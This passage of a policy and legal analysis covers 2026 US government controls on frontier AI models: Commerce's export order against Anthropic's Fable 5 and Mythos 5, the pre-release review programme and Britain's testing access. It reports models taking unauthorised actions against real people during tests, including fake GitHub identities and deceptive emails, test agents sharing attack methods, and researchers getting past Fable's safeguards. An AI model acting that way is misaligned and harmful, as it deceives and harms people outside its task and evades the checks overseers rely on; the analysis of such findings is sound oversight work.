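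The control therefore stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the new rule on remote access to chips removed it. Holland & Knight notes that BIS also removed a companion provision that had covered some model weights trained abroad with American technology.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the general public. A week earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models and explicitly did not create any compulsory licensing.

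The Commerce letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. It was an is-informed letter, so BIS did not have to publish a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters dealt with specific buyers, while this one covered every foreign person.

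NewsTimes (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg story, quotes the main instruction, which required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, including deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so Anthropic's own foreign engineers could no longer use the models they had worked on.

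Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who sued over it on behalf of a customer. Anthropic explained the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It left its older models running. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it said this action did not meet that standard.

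Commerce had formally asked for a licence application, but in practice its demand amounted to a recall, because BIS took about two months to process an ordinary application and Anthropic could not build a nationality check for hundreds of millions of users in one evening.

### Stated and reported reasons

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in iTnews. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be right, because he stated the conclusion the regulation requires but none of the facts behind it. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

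In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce has not published that evaluation.

The public account of what prompted the decision comes from Anthropic and the press. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and their report reached the government. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

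The two sides agree that a weakness existed but disagree about how much it mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the administration's account, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks considered the weakness grave and said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. An official similarly told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

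Anthropic described the weakness as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor. When the company repeated the most serious demonstration in Amazon's report, every other model it tried could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, anything that blocking Fable denied a foreign intelligence service was available elsewhere.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models, so others could check its results. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

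The government could still have reasonably worried that the next person to get past a safeguard might find something dangerous, even if the first finding was harmless. These tests do not rule that out. By Anthropic's account, Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic replied that no safeguard in the industry is perfect, and that recalling models over narrow weaknesses would halt nearly all new releases.

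Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities. This evidence is circumstantial, because Hegseth's reaction does not show why Lutnick acted, and Amazon's report gave Commerce a reason to look at Anthropic first.

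### How the requirement ended

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Lutnick had weighed the "diversion risks" and decided that safeguards were good enough for certain trusted partners to have Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported the letter.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed under the full restriction.

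The version with fewer safeguards came back first. Its users were a short list of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, so Commerce could judge them one by one, as export licensing is designed to do. Commerce had no comparable way to judge Fable's users.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. DW, citing a copy seen by Reuters, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

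- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic said the same day that it had trained an additional filter, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It promised the government staff and computing power for joint testing, and earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Fable was back online worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a "fragile truce".

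Lutnick reserved the right for Commerce to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for that decision and offered no notice, hearing or appeal, as the law firm Spencer Fane notes. A licence at least has written conditions that an exporter can read before shipping. Relations had improved by September, when Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

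### Two legal grounds

Bloomberg published the June letter on 16 June, and lawyers could then see which powers Lutnick had cited. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, identifies two:

- **Interim controls on emerging technology.** Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
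- **Diversion to military intelligence.** Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an "unacceptable risk" that a military intelligence body in certain countries, including China and Russia, will use or obtain the item.

BIS can use its military intelligence power immediately by sending a letter, but the power covers only a set list of countries. Lutnick applied it to the whole world, so a Canadian accountant needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for this, but thought the determination of risk had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do.

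The emerging technology power has no such list, but it may require a procedure. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Lutnick (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They read the next part of the same section as requiring an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as subject to control. They asked whether Commerce had met those requirements, whether other models had the same abilities, and who could restore access.

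The order thus combined the speed of one power with the geographical reach of the other. If the lawmakers read the Act correctly, neither power alone would have authorised the whole order.

### Is using a model an export?

Another difficulty with both grounds is that BIS can require a licence only for the export, re-export or transfer of something its regulations cover. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control.

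Model weights fit export controls most easily because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses a model, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that this could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Outputs, meaning the text or code a model produces, could count if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. An answer reaches the user, so Anthropic has clearly released it. However, Lutnick restricted the models by name and did not mention particular outputs, and most of what users ask Fable for is unrelated to any controlled item.

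The letter restricted access to the running model, which is the kind of control with the weakest support in earlier rules. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS treated remote use of software as outside its controls if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies that sell online services have relied on those opinions since.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar argument from the wording of the regulations. A deemed export requires a "release" that reveals the technology, and in 2016 BIS wrote that potential access is not enough. Fable's users see its replies but not its weights, design or source code.

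The regulations also treat showing source code, which people can read, to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but not giving them object code, the version that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can nevertheless reconstruct something like the source code from object code. A model's replies reveal even less about how the model works than object code reveals about how a program works.

The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exemption for published software. That argument seems weaker because Anthropic had never published the Fable model itself, although anyone could buy access to it.

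### The Remote Access Security Act

When the letter went out, Congress was already considering whether to give BIS power over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the bill would add remote access to the activities BIS can license and penalise, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. Its stated purpose is "to provide for control of remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

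The Remote Access Security Act's Senate sponsors, Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden, said that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access (Sen. McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins). In late July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress, and by mid-November it had not become law.

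Critics of the June order argue that Congress would not be debating this power if Commerce already had it. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and judges are usually cautious about reading much into a bill that has not passed. The argument is stronger here because BIS itself had asked for the law. The bill's sponsors were also mainly concerned with Chinese companies renting American chips, not with ordinary people abroad using chatbots.

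### The government's best reply

Commerce has not published a legal defence, but lawyers who studied the order have suggested what one might contain. The best argument probably starts with the model's outputs. If a model can produce information that the regulations control, and the company's safeguards do not reliably stop it, then every open account is a possible unlicensed export. BIS cannot review each of millions of answers, so closing access until the safeguards improve would be a precaution, like holding a shipment until inspectors can open the boxes. Rozenshtein thinks the order would have to rest on something like this argument. If so, its legality depends on how well Fable's safeguards worked, which is disputed.

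Commerce could also point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train another model to copy its abilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Commerce could argue that enough access therefore amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. The object code rule is a problem for this argument, because the regulations do not treat object code as source code just because someone could laboriously recover the source from it. The risk of distillation would also justify limits on heavy users more readily than a ban on everyone.

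The worldwide scope is easier to defend on practical grounds than on the regulation's text. Anthropic admitted that it could not check nationality in real time, so a ban limited to Chinese and Russian users would have been easy to evade. Commerce could argue that the regulation concerns the risk of diversion to China or Russia, and that diversion can start anywhere.

It is not clear that other legal powers would have worked better. The Harvard essay considers Treasury's sanctions, which already restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the law behind those sanctions protects the free exchange of "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. A separate emergency order on communications technology was written for imports.

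BIS has since adopted a broader view of remote use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the bureau maintained in its November chip rule that its 2023 restrictions already covered chips in third countries whose computing power goes to Chinese companies. This suggests that the old advisory opinions may not bind it for long. But the chip control applies to the shipment of a chip to a foreign data centre, whereas only questions and answers cross the border when someone abroad uses Fable. The June order looks defensible for Anthropic's foreign staff with access to the weights, but doubtful for its ordinary customers.

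### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web, 2026).

Legion claimed that the order exceeded the authority granted by the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers law behind most sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable's outputs were protected informational materials. This argument faced an obstacle because that protection comes from the emergency powers law, and Lutnick had relied on the Export Control Reform Act.

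Commerce lifted the requirement a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned because it had little left to win. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records the outcome at the end of July. The lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

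An order that lasts 18 days is hard to test in court because it can end before a judge rules. Anthropic was the company best placed to sue, but it complied and negotiated. Any developer in the same position would face a similar choice, since a lawsuit takes months and a deal with the Commerce Department may take weeks.

### Who decided

Kessler told the House committee that the June order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. He said is-informed letters do not always follow the procedure BIS uses for licence applications, S&P Global reported.

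The technical assessment also came from outside his bureau. Kessler said that work belonged elsewhere in Commerce and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Commerce could accept that the safeguards were strong and still consider the remaining risk too high, but it has not explained how it weighed the two.

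The June order differed from an ordinary licence case at almost every step:

| | Ordinary licence application | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The exporter | Commerce |
| Who reviews | BIS, with State, Defense and Energy | Commerce alone, as far as any formal review goes |
| Time limit | 90 days, with pauses | None ("until further notice") |
| If nobody acts | A silent department counts as not objecting | The models stay unavailable |
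| Who settles disagreement | Committees, then the President | No stated procedure |

If Anthropic had applied for a licence, BIS could have referred the application to State, Defense and Energy, and any of them could have appealed an approval. Commerce instead removed the requirement by letter, so the three departments had no formal say in the shutdown or the release, though they may have had an informal one. Anthropic had worked on the June executive order with the Treasury, two White House offices and national security agencies, and Kessler's testimony does not show which of them, if any, Lutnick consulted.

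There is a good argument for letting one agency impose a stop by itself. A wrong stop costs money but can end within days, while nobody can take back a dangerous capability that has already spread. Waiting for four departments to agree would have defeated the purpose of an emergency order. The argument is weaker for the decisions that followed. Over the next 18 days, Commerce had time to ask State or Defense whether the stop should continue, which foreign users mattered, and whether the commitments were enough to lift it. A second agency would have been most useful for security in the decision to lift the stop, which Commerce made alone.

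Members of both parties questioned the approach at Kessler's hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of advanced models, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

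Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review. Kessler replied, according to S&P Global, that developers who ignore the executive order's process now know that BIS can restrict their models. A company that declines the review now has to consider that it could receive an order like Anthropic's, even if it thinks it would eventually win in court.

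## How does the US government review unreleased AI models and findings?

AI companies can let the US government test their most capable models before release, but no law requires them to. The programme is based on an executive order from June 2026 and a framework that the White House finished in August but has not made public. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also limited the launch of a model in June at the government's request. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's official testers until American officials had tested them.

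### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Under Section 3, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

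The order divides the work among several parts of the government:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) | Develop the classified tests and design the voluntary framework |
| Director of the NSA | Decides which models are covered, after consulting White House officials and CISA |
| National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House | Advises on the tests, the framework and each decision about coverage |
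| Commerce, through its standards institute | Advises on the tests and the framework |

Commerce, which licenses exports and houses the testing office CAISI, has only an advisory role. The State Department has no named role, although the lead departments must coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate". This arrangement is reasonable for a review meant to protect American computer systems, but it leaves nobody responsible for deciding what allies may see.

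The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify under the order's wording.

Section 3 of the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It gives officials no power to refuse a release and sets no risk standard for releases. If the testers have not finished after 30 days, the order does not stop the developer from releasing the model. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an earlier version reportedly allowed 90 days, and lobbying shortened the period.

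In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, technology policy specialist Adam Conner sees a "stark contradiction" between this clause and the export controls on Anthropic. He has a point politically, but the two can coexist legally because the clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves departments' powers under other laws. Commerce relied on export control law, so a developer cannot treat the order as a promise that nobody will block a release.

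### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, before the framework existed and on the same day that Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of American organisations. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was starting with a small group of partners "at their request". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

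The delay lasted 12 days. No rule required OpenAI to wait, and no official had to publish a reason or cite a legal authority. It is unclear how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their names with the government, while PYMNTS reported that the administration had approved them. The same article quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

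Conner thinks OpenAI complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. On the day of the announcement, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly described the order as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. Altman's complaint suggests that OpenAI would not have chosen the delay, though nobody outside the company can say what it would have done without the Anthropic case. In July, Kessler warned Congress that developers who ignore the review know BIS can restrict their models, which supports Conner's reading.

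### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the order's deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, so many people expected to read it. An official told reporters that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still private on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

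Most public knowledge of its contents comes from unnamed people who learned about a White House meeting with companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports these terms:

- The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly.
- It excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them once a developer has released them.
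- During the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reads the limit on employees as including the developer's own staff. If so, a company would have to restrict its own use of a new model for up to 30 days, which could cost it more than a delayed launch would.

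Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Only at that stage can testers judge the safeguards that users will face, but by then a company may have been using the model internally for months. OpenAI's researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to early May, when AI agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving each other notes and sharing ways to attack systems. A review shortly before release would come too late for an incident like that. Chatham House also argues that restrictions just before release do not slow the development of more powerful models.

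The exemption for open models, whose weights anyone can download, also covers Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The programme is voluntary, so it could hardly have covered them anyway. It depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about, according to a person familiar with the talks cited in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

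This explanation does not fit American companies that publish weights, which could submit a model as OpenAI does. Exempting them is odd on security grounds, because a test before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability. Anthropic switched Fable off within hours, but no company can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The best counterargument is that open models have usually been weaker than the leading closed ones and that anyone can test them after release, but it holds only while open models remain weaker. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials at the same meeting told companies they were considering extending the review to open models.

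Not all companies that publish weights welcomed the exemption. Some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models if those came to look "government-approved". Officials also had not invited many smaller companies to the meeting.

### Britain's access to new models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests leading models before release by agreement with the companies. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of "only a handful" of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

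Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1. Like the June pair, Mythos 5.1 and the publicly available Fable 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains. AISI could presumably test Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but it would learn more from Mythos 5.1 about how much damage the model could do in a cyberattack.

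Anthropic said, without giving a reason, that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Before the June order, the company had been extending its Mythos programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The organisations on the list that Commerce approved on 26 June were American. One possible explanation for the restriction is that Anthropic kept to a similar list after the licence requirement ended.

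On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched two days earlier. It is unclear whether officials had already made the request when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

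The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before OpenAI and Anthropic shared their models with partners, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. If a model can find unknown flaws in American networks, the government has good reason to want them fixed before anyone else, even a close ally, can use the model to look for them.

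A senior official told Politico that this had "been our policy with every new frontier model". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* also reports the remark. However, AISI had tested Mythos and Fable before their June release, and its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in September that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before launch. American testers may have gone first each time, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

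The request was about who tested first, but it could easily have ended AISI's early access. If American officials receive a nearly finished model and keep it for up to 30 days, others may have no time to test it before launch. Britain would then have to wait for the launch to get a commercial AI model, even though it receives secret data on American nuclear weapons.

This is the closest case in AI to an approval requirement for a foreign transfer. An American company wanted to give an allied government access to sensitive technology, and officials asked it to wait until they were satisfied. Anthropic, at least, appears to have complied. But the request came from a White House office that does not license exports, and it had no published risk standard, deadline or route of appeal. By contrast, Defense Department officials deciding whether to share a military secret with Britain have written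 criteria and a committee to settle disputes.

The request also put AISI's independent testing at risk. In July AISI found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 of them by Mythos. The actions included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. By then the US government had lifted its controls on Mythos 5, and it cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch that month. American testers may have seen the same behaviour without reporting it publicly. AISI had switched off important safeguards and given the models internet access, so ordinary users would not necessarily see such behaviour, but testing by a second body with its own methods still produced useful findings.

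Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on voluntary testing "has no teeth" and called for compulsory testing. A British law could require testing for models sold in Britain, but it could not easily make an American company defy its own government over an unreleased model.

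The British government played down the dispute and lobbied against the request. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access. He credited conversations at a recent summit with King Charles, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The White House and the two companies did not immediately confirm the change to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Asked whether the agreement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

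The framework may not settle the matter either. When officials presented it in August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner", according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October, the day after Narayan's announcement, Conner was still asking whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

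### Weaknesses in cryptography

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered flaws in some of the encryption that the internet relies on, while testing models they had not yet released. The companies described the flaws only in general terms, in a joint statement on 5 December that OpenAI published on its website. The flaws have always existed because they lie in the underlying mathematics. They pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which use different mathematics to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

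The two companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates. They also began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common cryptography. Both now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

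Executive Order 14409 had directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies could cooperate on finding and patching software flaws. A mathematical weakness is harder to fix than a software flaw because everyone who uses the method has to replace it. That takes years, and a published attack could still be used in the meantime. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to speed up the change, without explaining the weaknesses.

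The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the research itself and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article of 6 December, also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every company did. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

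The companies' statement did not announce a pause. It cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She favours careful disclosure but thinks nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

Goldwasser's argument depends on whether a rival is more likely to rediscover the weaknesses than to steal them. If rediscovery is likely, a pause delays defenders and does little to help them. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports her argument, although both had some of the world's best models, which a rival might lack. If theft is likelier, a pause makes more sense, because every new result on a company's servers adds to what a spy could take. Better company security would reduce that risk without stopping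 the research, but officials would have to trust it.

The companies did not need government approval to publish the findings. A new way to build a nuclear weapon would be Restricted Data as soon as someone thought of it, but American law has no equivalent category for cryptography. The companies asked for the government's view, which was consultation in the sense used earlier, and an objection would not by itself have made publication illegal.

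Withholding the methods may have changed the work's legal status, because it takes the work outside the export rules' exemption for published research. If the methods count as controlled technology, explaining them to a foreign colleague could now require a licence.

Other governments depend on the same cryptography, but the statement mentions consulting only the United States. American officials and two companies therefore appear to have decided what everyone else would learn, and when.

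### Axios's report of rejected models

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models".

This is one outlet's account, and VandeHei did not name the models, say when it happened or give a reason. "Pulled back" could describe the known cases of Fable, Mythos and perhaps GPT-5.6, but "rejected" would be new. If officials have told a company not to release a model and the company has obeyed, officials in the voluntary programme have something close to a power of concurrence, which section 3 of the order does not give them. Officials may instead have raised concerns, and the company may have chosen to do more work.

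VandeHei called the government's handling of the cryptography findings "smart, proactive thinking" and argued that only the NSA has the skill and staff to test the best models. He thinks the NSA's role almost certainly helped Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, become head of Trump's new AI task force. In October the task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

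### The argument over secrecy

The secret framework has drawn criticism from opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, complained that a rulebook does not work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". By September, a coalition of left and right was asking the White House to publish it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). As the title suggests, secrecy can favour the large companies that have seen the rules.

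Conner worries most about abuse. In his hypothetical example, officials make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, without anyone knowing. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to require disclosure and give companies access to the courts.

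In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) considers it reasonable to review models before release but objects to keeping the rules secret along with the tests. Export controls have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified, so companies could tell whether a rule covered them without learning what the NSA could break. She thinks technical findings should be secret, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. She also notes that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments, which removed one of the few ways for outsiders to check the government's work.

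The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests and their results. Publishing the attacks that testers try would help developers prepare models to pass, and publishing what a new model can break would help attackers. A columnist at Semafor argued that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also thought there was little to hide so far, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

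Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended the informal approach on other grounds, saying a regulatory regime would "strangle" innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. That is a reason to make rules easy to change, but officials could still publish them. His office's request about Britain shows what can happen without published rules. OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide whether to refuse an ally's testers based on a private message, and the British government had nothing to appeal.

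## Could a formal approval requirement work for AI models and capability details?

A formal approval requirement could plausibly work for sending copies of model weights abroad and for giving foreign organisations a model with weakened safeguards. Both involve a small number of deliberate transfers that officials can identify and examine. The requirement would be harder to apply to ordinary customers, who are too numerous to review this way, and to training methods, which people can carry in their memory. Test results that reveal a dangerous capability are the most awkward case, because the people who need them urgently may be abroad.

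### Model weights

Suppose an American developer proposes installing its best model in an allied government's data centre. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, could judge what the model can do. The NSA could judge whether the data centre is secure against spies, and the State Department could judge how the ally is likely to use the model.

Existing export law fits model weights better than anything else in AI, because weights are a file that crosses a border and stays with the recipient. BIS had a control on weights, numbered 4E091, until November 2026, so it could probably issue another without new legal powers. Developers make few transfers of weights, so officials could review them one by one. Nobody can undo such a transfer, which makes a second agency's veto more valuable than it would be for a hosted service that the developer can switch off.

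Some copies of models would still go abroad without approval, through theft or through the publication of weights, which the export rules do not cover. A foreign company could also query a model through an ordinary account and train its own model on the answers. Developers would need permission to show the weights to their foreign engineers, since that would be a deemed export. The civil nuclear rules address this problem with a general authorisation for foreign employees who have passed security checks.

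### Remote access

The developer would also be the proposing party for remote access, but it may have hundreds of millions of users, too many for any agency to review individually. In June 2026, Anthropic could not even check its users' nationalities at short notice.

A workable rule would copy the civil nuclear system, in which officials approve a class of recipients in advance and examine only the exceptions. Customers in most countries could use the safeguarded version of a model under a general authorisation. The developer would need specific approval to give a foreign organisation a version with fewer safeguards, or to serve a customer who sends enough queries to copy the model. Officials could assess a few dozen named organisations, but they would have much more trouble assessing heavy users, because only the developer sees the traffic and the government would depend on the developer's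 reports.

Unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, the requirement's legal basis would be as doubtful as the June order's. Customers would get around many identity checks by using resellers or stolen accounts, and a customer the developer refused could use a Chinese model instead.

### Training methods

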